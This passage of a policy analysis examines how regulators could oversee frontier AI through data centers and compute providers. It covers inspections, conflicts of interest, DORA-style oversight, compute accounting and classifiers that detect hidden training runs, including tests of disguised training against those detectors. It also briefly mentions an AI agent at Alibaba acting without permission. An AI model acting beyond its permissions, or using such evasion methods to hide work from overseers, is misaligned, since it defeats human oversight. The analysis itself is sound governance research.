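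In July 2026 Smith sounded more favorable to regulation again. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, quotes him as saying that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs" but shouldn't be heavy-handed. He also said that frontier models need assessment before release. The previous month the Commerce Department had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Smith said this was the only regulatory tool available. The licence Microsoft proposed in 2023 would arguably have been another, because it tied the deployment of a powerful model to conditions at the data center. Nolan's account of the interview doesn't mention such licences, and Microsoft may have dropped the idea without renouncing it.

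Microsoft conceded in 2023 that the computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, and that better algorithms would probably make it a worse one. This affects all three designs. If a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention, neither the provider's invoices nor a count of the chips would reveal it. The leading developers, which use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s, haven't obviously reached that point, but a company trying to reproduce last year's frontier models could reach it sooner.

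### Inspectors enter the site

Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors at declared data centers who would compare chip identifiers with the site's inventory, check total computing power against any agreed limit, look for signs of tampering and examine records of large training runs. The inspectors could come at regular intervals, demand entry at short notice when they suspected a violation, or stay permanently. Permanent inspectors are the closest match in this literature to resident overseers. Wasil and colleagues take their models from arms control. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and its predecessor START I provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

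Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could use a chip count as evidence about training. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. The data center keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, and inspectors test the register, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. Finally, they add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. If a forbidden run would take seven million chip-hours and only one million are unexplained, the run didn't happen there.

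Counting chips and installing cameras could begin at once, given permission to enter. But rerunning jobs depends on computing facilities that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and they expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research. Wasil and colleagues add that data center inspections would probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run. Without those logs, an inspector could establish how much computing power a site has, but not necessarily what it was used for.

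An inspector at a known data center won't find an unknown one. For that, Wasil and colleagues turn to satellite images, energy and customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory onward is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Sales and rental records are therefore the main way to expose an unregistered developer, and an inspector posted in a server hall would contribute little. The inspector is especially useful for confirming that the declared chips exist and stay where they are.

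This work was written for treaties between states, which limits its use to a domestic regulator. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral agreement. They assume that a government with enormous resources is trying to cheat, and their main example is a ban on training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would have to show that no undeclared run is taking place. A US regulator dealing with Amazon or Anthropic has a much easier task, since it can legally demand documents and punish lying. But it also wants to know whether a declared run is safe, which it can't learn from proof that no other run exists.

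As Scher and Thiergart say, many of the methods would also work domestically. They leave for future research which ones would still be worth the trouble against an ordinary company. Cameras on every rack might be excessive where an auditor could compare invoices. Even against a hostile state, Wasil and colleagues propose supplementing oversight at the data center with separate inspections of developers, including code reviews and staff interviews.

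### Providers with a stake in their customers

All of this assumes that the provider is a more trustworthy witness than the developer, and the financial ties between them give good reason to doubt that.

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026. It received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reading of a regulatory filing. At the end of that quarter OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, which isn't extra revenue. In October 2025 OpenAI had also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in outstanding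 commercial contracts at the end of 2025. Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* reported a $5 billion Microsoft investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced with a $30 billion deal for computing capacity.

Amazon is tied just as closely to Anthropic. It held 14.7% of the company after Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, a stake worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to AktienCheck's *Amazons Aktiendepot*. The stake could grow if Amazon converts the notes it holds. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together own more than 28% of Anthropic, according to finanzen.at's *Amazon and Alphabet Will Own Over 28% of Anthropic After Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic committed in its prospectus to buying at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon over the coming years, as Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר*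 (2026) reported. Amazon (2026) also announced a new cloud agreement with OpenAI in its third-quarter results, and it sells both developers' models to its customers.

These ties would put a provider's compliance staff in an awkward position. If Amazon told a regulator that Anthropic had exceeded a training threshold, it could delay a customer's work, lose rent and reduce the value of its own shares in that customer by billions. A violation could go unreported without anyone ordering a cover-up, if staff accepted a thin explanation for an odd pattern of use. The scheme of Heim and colleagues relies heavily on how staff judge such explanations. A provider that owned no shares in the developer would still depend on the rent it pays.

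Providers that compete with their customers face the opposite temptation. Google and SpaceXAI both train their own frontier models and supply computing power to Anthropic. Detailed records of Anthropic's training would be commercially useful to either company, as would the power to slow suspicious jobs. Providers already ration computing power for business reasons. When chips were scarce, The Decoder reported, Microsoft served its own products first, then its research teams, then its cloud customers. A developer whose job suddenly slowed might find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or business.

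Heim and colleagues recognize that close links between providers and developers complicate oversight. They insist that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal, but they leave a detailed discussion of competition to others. Supporters of data center oversight can reasonably reply that the provider can keep the records without being the only one to judge them. A law could require every provider to report any customer above a fixed threshold, so that its staff couldn't choose whom to name. An outside auditor could then compare the provider's invoices with the developer's declarations for a sample of accounts. To hide a large run, the two companies would have to agree on the same false figures, and a resident inspector who could read the power meters and count the chips might still catch them.

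The reply is convincing for measurements such as chip-hours. It is weaker for enforcement, because an auditor can't easily show that a provider was too slow to cut off a customer worth a tenth of its revenue. A regulator could address this by deciding when to cut off a customer and having the provider only carry out the decision. An outsider at the provider would need protection from the same pressures as one at the developer, including friendly hosts and limited access. The outsider would also have to keep one customer's secrets from another.

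The reply is also weaker for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, where one management could adjust both the developer's and the provider's records. Auditors there would have to start from what outsiders can confirm, such as the site's electricity supply and the machines, so physical inspection is most useful at these companies.

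## The case for dividing duties between developer and compute provider

An auditor can compare a provider's invoices with a developer's declarations only if both companies have to keep records. Supporters of divided duties therefore argue that each company should answer for what it controls. The compute provider would answer for who rents the machines, how much computing each customer uses and who can enter the building, and the developer for what the model can do, how staff test it and who may use it.

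Heim and colleagues compare a compute provider's role to an airline's. Airlines must keep a security plan, record who is on board, verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, but they aren't expected to investigate what passengers will do after landing. Similarly, a provider could verify a customer's identity and add up its compute usage without judging whether its model is dangerous.

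One reason to divide the duties is that each company can fix problems the other can't. A developer that rents its chips can't repair a lock at the data center, and the provider can't fix a scoring rule that rewards cheating. If the law put every duty on the developer, it would have to police the provider by contract, while a provider with every duty would have to vouch for models it can't inspect. Dividing the duties also preserves the two sets of records that an auditor needs.

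Dividing duties risks leaving some task to neither company. Cloud companies already split security with their customers. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the basic software, and the customer secures its own programs, accounts and data. In 2019 an intruder took personal data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a US bank that stored the data on Amazon's cloud. The intruder got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. The split didn't prevent the theft, but it made it fairly clear whom to punish. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $80 million and didn't fine Amazon, although two senators had asked for an investigation into whether Amazon shared the blame.

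The table below applies the split to six duties. Its last column gives an example of what could go wrong if each company assumed the other had done the work.

| Duty | Who can perform it | Who can check it | What goes wrong if both assume the other did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the user | The provider, for whoever rents the cluster; the developer or a cloud that resells its model, for whoever uses the model | A regulator with access to both customer lists | A banned user reaches the model through a reseller, and neither company has verified who it is |
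| Scale of a run | The developer declares it; the provider calculates an upper limit from chip-hours | An auditor who can combine records from all of the developer's providers | A run split among several providers crosses a legal threshold, and nobody reports it |
| Physical security | The building operator and the compute provider | A site inspector; the developer, if its contract allows audits | The developer relies on a security certificate that covers a different building |
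| Evaluations | The developer, or outside evaluators it admits | A supervisor or embedded evaluator; the provider can only ask for proof | The developer changes the model after testing, and the provider runs the untested version |
| Incident reports | Both: the provider sees accounts and network traffic, and the developer sees the model's outputs and what staff did | A regulator that receives both reports | The provider forwards a complaint to the developer and closes the case; the developer treats it as a network fault |
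| Halting | The developer can stop a run or withdraw a model; the provider can suspend the account or cut the power | A regulator that orders drills | Each waits for the other, or one cluster stops while a copy of the model runs elsewhere |

Evaluations are the easiest duty to assign. According to Heim and colleagues, a compute provider can't currently tell whether a developer ran a particular evaluation unless it inspects the developer's code and data, so the developer has to be responsible for evaluations.

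The duty to report a run's scale is harder to assign because the run may be split among providers, none of which sees all of it. Suppose a law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer spreads 1.2 × 10²⁶ evenly over three providers. Each provider counts 4 × 10²⁵ and has nothing to report. The providers could share their figures, but exchanging customer information with competitors may raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim therefore want the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report to the government at a lower threshold and for officials to add up the figures.

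Either company can halt a run, so a law would need to settle who acts first. The developer can usually do it with less damage, because it can save its work and withdraw one model while leaving others running. The provider's power matters if the developer is slow or unwilling, or has lost control of its own accounts. A law could give the developer a short deadline and have the provider act on a regulator's order if the developer missed it. Without such a rule, a provider that cuts off a major customer on its own judgment risks a lawsuit, so it has good reason to wait.

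One official with legal access to both companies' records could make many of these comparisons from one place, so two resident overseers aren't strictly necessary. Although financial regulators have this kind of access in their industry, hardly any regulator has it to both companies in AI.

### How the EU examines banks and their cloud providers

Many banks now run important systems on the same few clouds, so a failure at one provider could disrupt several banks at once. Regulators in Europe and the United States have responded by examining the provider as well as the bank. The most detailed scheme is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, banking supervisors still supervise the banks, while separate officials oversee the technology suppliers that the financial sector depends on most.

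The process begins with designation. Every bank, insurer or other company that DORA covers keeps a register of its technology contracts. Each year the European Supervisory Authorities, three EU agencies that between them regulate banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. Their joint *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes two rounds, in which officials first apply six numerical criteria to the registers and then five qualitative ones to the remaining suppliers. They consider how many financial companies use a supplier, how important those companies are, whether they use it for critical functions and how hard it would be to switch. A supplier has six weeks to object.

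The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA on 18 November 2025, with 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and mentions data center operators and telecommunications companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) adds Oracle. These four hyperscalers supply much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

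DORA gives each designated supplier one lead overseer, the agency whose sector holds the largest share of assets among the supplier's financial customers. The European Banking Authority became lead overseer for all 19 suppliers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The agencies have pooled their staff in a single directorate so that a supplier doesn't face three separate examinations. The suppliers pay fees to cover the cost.

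Each supplier has its own joint examination team, which does the daily work. Its members come from the three agencies and from the national authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. The arrangement needs a lot of people. Banco de España, the Spanish central bank, counts more than 50 authorities from 27 countries and has contributed two full-time staff. Each team follows one company all year, much as a resident overseer would, but most of its regular monitoring is desk work. Team members meet the supplier's managers and specialists and read organization charts, technology budgets, security test reports and audited accounts.

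Every year the overseers assess the risks at each supplier and draw up an examination plan. The supplier sees a draft and has 15 days to explain how the plan could affect customers outside finance. An AI overseer at a shared cluster would face the same problem, since an inspection prompted by one customer can easily disturb or expose another.

Once the plan calls for a visit, the EU's DORA lets inspectors enter any of the supplier's business premises, including head offices and operation centers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires it. In a general investigation, which is less intrusive, they can copy records, call in company representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. They normally give notice but can skip it if it would defeat the purpose. Outside the EU, they need the supplier's consent, and the local authority must not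 object.

### Recommendations, penalties and the bank's own duty

The lead overseer sends recommendations to the supplier within three months of finishing an inspection. It might ask for faster security updates, or advise against using a subcontractor in a country where doing so would endanger financial stability. The recommendations aren't binding, but a supplier that rejects one must explain why. If the overseers find the explanation insufficient, they publish the supplier's name and the nature of the problem.

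The lead overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information, obstructing an investigation or inspection, or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not simply for rejecting the recommendation. The maximum fine is 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of $100 billion a year could be fined about $2.7 million a day and roughly $500 million in all, or half a percent of a year's turnover. A hyperscaler could afford this, though it would probably dislike the publicity.

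The stronger threat is to stop customers from using the provider. As a last resort, a national authority can require a bank to suspend or end its use of a supplier's service. AI regulators could similarly forbid a developer to train on the machines of a provider that refuses inspection. But the threat would be less credible if the developer had no alternative provider. Changing cloud providers is slow and expensive for a bank, but a developer that needs several hundred thousand chips might not find another provider with enough available.

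DORA doesn't let a bank pass its responsibility to its cloud provider. A contract for a critical or important function must give the bank and its supervisor the right to enter the supplier's premises, inspect them and copy relevant documents. If this would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The contract must also name the regions or countries where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and the supplier must tell the bank before changing them. A similar clause in AI contracts would help a supervisor learn where a model was trained.

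Bank supervisors also continue to examine how each bank would cope if its provider failed. According to Libnanews' *Banks* (2026), the European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029, published on 19 November 2026, include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers. The central bank will also tell banks about risks that the overseers find at their suppliers, so that the banks can deal with them too.

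The incident figures support examining both banks and their suppliers. Financial companies in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with failures at outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). A regulator that examined only the banks would have had no direct view of the source of those incidents, while examining only the suppliers would have told it little about most of the rest. However, the figures cover all outside suppliers and don't show how many incidents started at the 19 on the list.

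It is too early to tell whether inspecting the suppliers has made them safer. By the end of 2025 the agencies had set up the examination teams and drafted plans for 2026, the first full year of oversight. No findings from the 2026 inspections appear to be public, and they may never be. The recommendations go privately to the supplier and the authorities that supervise its customers, and the supplier is named publicly only if it refuses to follow them without good reason. Outsiders could therefore have almost no evidence that the scheme works, even if it improves security considerably.

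### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom began overseeing cloud providers on 13 July 2026. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The first four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The FCA shares the oversight with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers.

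The British scheme puts binding rules on the provider, whereas DORA relies largely on recommendations. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains that regulators can enforce operational resilience rules on the four designated firms for the services they supply to the financial sector. The rules cover matters such as governance, risk management and the provider's own supply chain, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Morrison Foerster also reports that the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, urged the government in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The first four designations cover the cloud part of that request. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

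A provider that serves banks in both the UK and the EU could face two sets of inspectors asking much the same questions. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2026) describes an agreement that British and EU regulators signed in January 2026 to share information and plan visits together.

The United States has had a simpler rule since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, a federal banking agency can examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Nobody has to designate the company first, because the agency's authority depends on the work the company does. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. They were reportedly interested in its resilience and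 backup systems.

The American rule would suit AI fairly well. A law could let the agency that supervises a developer examine any training or inference done for that developer as if it happened in the developer's own building. An overseer at Anthropic could then examine a training run in New Carlisle without first needing a separate regime for Amazon. But the agency would see only what the provider does for supervised developers. It would have no right to examine the provider's records of an unregistered company, and access to such records is one of the main reasons for going to the provider.

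### What the examiners look for

Financial examiners at a cloud provider check whether the service will keep running. DORA requires them to assess security (including the physical security of data centers), backup plans, testing, incident handling and how easily a customer can take its data elsewhere. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from the EU's securities regulator, gives the objective as sound management of technology risk, so that the providers' services to financial companies remain resilient.

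The examination teams have no mandate to find out what another customer's model can do. The European Supervisory Authorities' guide excludes issues with services that a provider supplies to customers outside regulated finance. A team could therefore inspect the locks and backup generators at a Microsoft data center and have no reason to ask what OpenAI was training there. If a bank used an OpenAI model for something important, the team could ask whether the service was secure and reliable, but it would not test the model for dangerous abilities.

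In July 2026, the agencies issued a statement on how financial companies should manage the technology risks from frontier models, especially cyber risks. It wasn't directed at the suppliers of those models and gave them no new legal duties, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). The statement will still have some effect on suppliers, because banks have to include requirements on audits, incidents and subcontractors in their contracts.

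Some of the work that financial examiners already do would be useful to an AI regulator. The controls that keep intruders away from a bank's data also help protect a developer's weights, if the compute provider uses them in the halls where the weights are. The regulator could ask for the examiners' findings on building access and security updates instead of sending its own team to repeat the checks. The law might have to change first, since the findings are confidential and the examiners collected them for a different purpose.

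DORA exempts technology companies that serve only their own corporate group, leaving the financial company's supervisor to oversee the risks. Copying this for AI would be awkward because the exemption could cover the computing power that Google, Meta and SpaceX supply to their own labs, where outsiders have the fewest independent records. The exemption would be tolerable only if the developer's supervisor could also examine the data center.

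The other difficulty is that financial examiners regard an interruption as a failure. DORA requires the lead overseer to minimize the risk of disrupting the provider's other customers. An overseer of frontier AI might need to know that the provider could stop a customer's work within minutes and keep it stopped. A provider can build for both continuous service and rapid shutdown, but the staff, the drills and probably the instincts of the examiners would differ.

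### Two attempts to divide the duties for AI

California nearly put this division into law with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill gave duties to developers of very large models and separate duties to anyone operating a large computing cluster. It defined such a cluster partly by its speed, at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At the 8-bit rate that Epoch AI uses, this is about 50,000 H100s, a small fraction of what today's largest sites have.

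The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. For a newly trained model, that initially meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from and the times of access. The operator would have had to keep its records for seven years, and the state's Attorney General could have requested them.

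The bill would have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, test the model for its ability to cause critical harm, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both the developer and the operator would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. This duplication was sensible because if one switch had failed, the state would still have had another. But the bill didn't specify when the operator must use its switch, so it would have left open who acts first.

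Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That objection didn't concern the bill's duties for operators, so the veto is weak evidence about whether those duties would have worked. SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed a year later, required developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it left out SB 1047's requirement that operators check their customers.

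The federal government tried to involve compute providers in oversight by having them identify their customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on very large training runs and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required US providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

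The proposal would have missed the developers that matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so Amazon and Microsoft would not have had to report on them. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the checks to domestic customers who reach frontier levels of computing power. Their scheme needs that extension to help with domestic safety.

Before the order came out, the newsletter Interconnected argued for treating clouds like banks, because the large clouds already serve banks and can meet demanding audit requirements. It also questioned whether an amount of computing power was the right trigger for reports. If a terrorist organization rents even a few chips, its identity matters more than the size of the job. The January proposal partly addressed this concern. Foreign customers would have had to identify themselves however little computing power they used, but the AI reports covered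 only large models.

A safety regulator has nearly the opposite priorities. It already knows who OpenAI is, so a customer check adds little about known developers unless the provider also reports their usage. Microsoft's licensing plan had raised concerns about regulatory capture, which Interconnected shared but had no good solution for.

The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The revocation didn't cover the 2021 order that first called for the identity checks, so the department may still have some authority to return to them. US cloud companies have to obey sanctions and export controls, but no general federal rule requires them to verify who is renting AI chips or tell the government how many a customer has used.

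### Whom the law binds now

The EU's AI Act puts the duties for frontier models on the developer, which it calls the model's provider. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code.

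The Act also requires the developer to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure, even if another company owns the building and the machines. OpenAI would presumably have to do this through its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft, much as a bank obtains inspection rights under DORA. But the rules for models impose no such duty on a company that only rents out the chips, and they give the Commission no team to examine one. If the contract is weak, the Commission can penalize the developer but has to rely on the developer to get the problem fixed.

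In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed duties for developers and data centers in separate bills. The law firm King & Spalding details the proposals in its analysis *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

The first bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. They would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run it. The current arrangement, under an executive order from June 2026, is voluntary. Warner's bill wouldn't let the agency block a release or force the developer to fix what testers found, but a developer that denied access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, which avoids the weakness of a computing threshold. But this definition leaves little for a compute provider to verify,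 since a provider can count operations but can't measure a model's abilities.

The second bill, S.5054, would make large data centers report their electricity and water use, backup power and some land-use information to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the data. It covers any facility with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. Companies couldn't use confidentiality agreements to withhold the data. Those that knowingly failed to report could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day.

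The energy reports would be of some use to an AI overseer, though Warner designed them for other purposes. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would run at most about 30,000 H100-equivalents, so clusters as large as those frontier developers now use would be well above the limit. An overseer could compare a site's published electricity use with the chips its owner had declared. But the required disclosures don't cover who rents the machines or what they run, and a site with several tenants would report only their combined total.

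In July, King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the end of the session, but expected the issues might return in 2027. If both bills became law, the National Security Agency would receive a model, but the required disclosures would not include where the developer had trained it. The Department of Energy would know how much power a data center used but not whose model was running there. Neither bill, as King & Spalding describes them, assigns anyone to combine the two agencies' information.

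## What an overseer can learn inside a data center

A compute provider's records cover far more than a site's electricity use. Heim and colleagues sort the relevant information into five layers, from the customer's name to the customer's code. They based their account of what providers collect on privacy policies and on interviews from late 2023 and early 2024, so some practices may have changed.

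| Layer | Examples | What it reveals | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses, access times | Who is renting | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and perhaps on what kind of task | Yes, to keep the service running | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
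| Node (one computer, often with several AI chips) | How busy the chips and their memory are | A closer estimate of the computation and the kind of task | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | What the task actually does | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

The last column applies to customers. A provider could alter its own records to protect a customer, and a company that trains models on its own machines could alter its records too.

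Customer information is the easiest to fake, which would matter if a shell company asked for 20,000 chips. Few customers need that many, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could investigate those that do as thoroughly as banks investigate high-risk clients, for whom a bank may commission an intelligence report on who ultimately owns the company.

Billing records are much more reliable because the provider allocates the chips and times their use. A customer can lie about why it wants 10,000 chips, but it can't easily persuade the provider that it had only 5,000.

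Providers collect cluster data to find faults. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests they are working on the same task. Traffic leaving the cluster can reveal other problems. For example, a firewall alert at Alibaba exposed an AI agent acting without permission. Node data come from counters built into the chips. A customer would have to change the work itself to change these readings.

A safety overseer could answer most of its questions by inspecting the workload layer, but cloud companies promise not to look at it. Their staff open customer data only with permission, to keep the cluster working properly, or when the law compels them. The same promise would restrict an overseer based at the provider, who would need legal power to override it.

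### Counting operations

Compute accounting is the estimation of how many operations a customer's workload has used. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. It is well below 100% in training because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other.

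Heim and colleagues apply this to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the revoked Executive Order 14110. They estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. Their footnote doesn't give a peak speed. The H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is 989 trillion operations per second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

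This is well over the threshold. The result would equal the threshold of 10²⁶ if each chip had a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second. At 989 trillion, 60,000 chips would reach the threshold in 57 days, and about 38,000 would reach it in 90 days. A regulator who treated 60,000 chips as the warning level could therefore miss a customer who reached the threshold with 40,000.

The provider's invoice gives the number of chips and the time, but not the utilization. At 100% utilization, the same cluster would perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, while below about 22% it would stay under the threshold. The number format adds further uncertainty because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit could reach the threshold in about half the time.

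Heim and colleagues distinguish two estimates of how much computation a customer uses. The theoretical estimate is based on the hardware allocated to the customer, and the empirical one on measurements such as chip activity, memory traffic and power. The empirical estimate is more precise, but it is still an upper limit for any single task, since some of the operations may belong to other work. They also recommend recording the rate of computation along with the total, because each provider's bill would show only part of a run split among several providers.

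Epoch AI put Stargate Abilene, a current site, at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. If OpenAI used the whole site for one run, with 16-bit arithmetic and 34% utilization, the run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about three and a half days. In 90 days the site could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 27 runs at the American threshold.

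Any tenant of this size could have crossed a threshold, so a provider learns little by checking whether one could have. Compute accounting is more useful for spotting a smaller, unknown customer or for checking a known developer's declarations. If OpenAI declared its training runs, experiments and inference separately, the amounts should add up to roughly what Oracle billed. A large gap would justify questions, but even a small one could hide a large training run, since 1% of Abilene's capacity over 90 days is still 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

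*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining this arithmetic with partial reruns of declared workloads. Faking convincing records would take computing power, and compute accounting limits how much a cheater has left for that. A verifier could also check whether the saved checkpoints improve at the rate predicted by scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power spent on it. All of this needs the developer's code and checkpoints, so a provider couldn't do it from its own records.

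### Telling training from inference

An estimate of the total computing power a customer used doesn't show what the customer used it for. Workload classification tries to infer the kind of task from technical measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little internet traffic. A provider could write rules based on such signs or train a classifier on labeled examples of workloads.

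Heim and colleagues point to encouraging results from the MIT Supercloud data, which contain technical records of over 3,000 workloads run on AI chips. Classifiers trained on these data were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. A regulator would need to tell training from inference, which is a somewhat different task. Heim and colleagues also doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers mostly ran the labeled workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and the workloads covered few types and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

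Some invented numbers show how serious that error rate is. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 workloads, including 20 large training runs that it must report, and its classifier mislabels 5% of each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not reportable | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Although the classifier is 95% accurate, only about one alert in six would be correct, because ordinary workloads are so much more common than reportable ones.

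The provider can improve on this by filtering workloads by size first. If it used invoices to narrow the 2,000 workloads to 100 large ones, including all 20 reportable runs, the same classifier would raise 19 correct alerts and 4 false ones. Staff could then follow up doubtful cases, as Heim and colleagues suggest. So few false alarms seem manageable, since the provider already knows these customers well.

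### Results from 2026

Classifiers have improved since the Supercloud work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together. Every second, they collected nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

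This success has a physical explanation. Inference only requires a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it.

The base-rate problem remains. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the provider in the illustration would get about 61 false alarms and 20 correct ones. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of their classifier's positive results were correct, but training made up more than 60% of the runs they collected. Training would be a far smaller share of the workloads at a general-purpose cloud.

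They also tested the classifier on disguised training. When the people disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the improved version caught 43% to 87% of the runs that used a method new to it. It did much better on training spread over several chips, which was harder to disguise. That is reassuring because frontier training always uses many chips.

The accuracy figures hold only if the readings are genuine. In Rahman and Tajdari's scenario, a developer renting machines controls its own programs but not the underlying system from which the provider takes the readings. A company that owns the machines controls both, and could invent the readings or replay old ones from a permitted task. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that no improvement to the classifier would solve this problem.

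Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured the chip from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, taking 10 million readings per second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't encountered. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% after they added a special rule.

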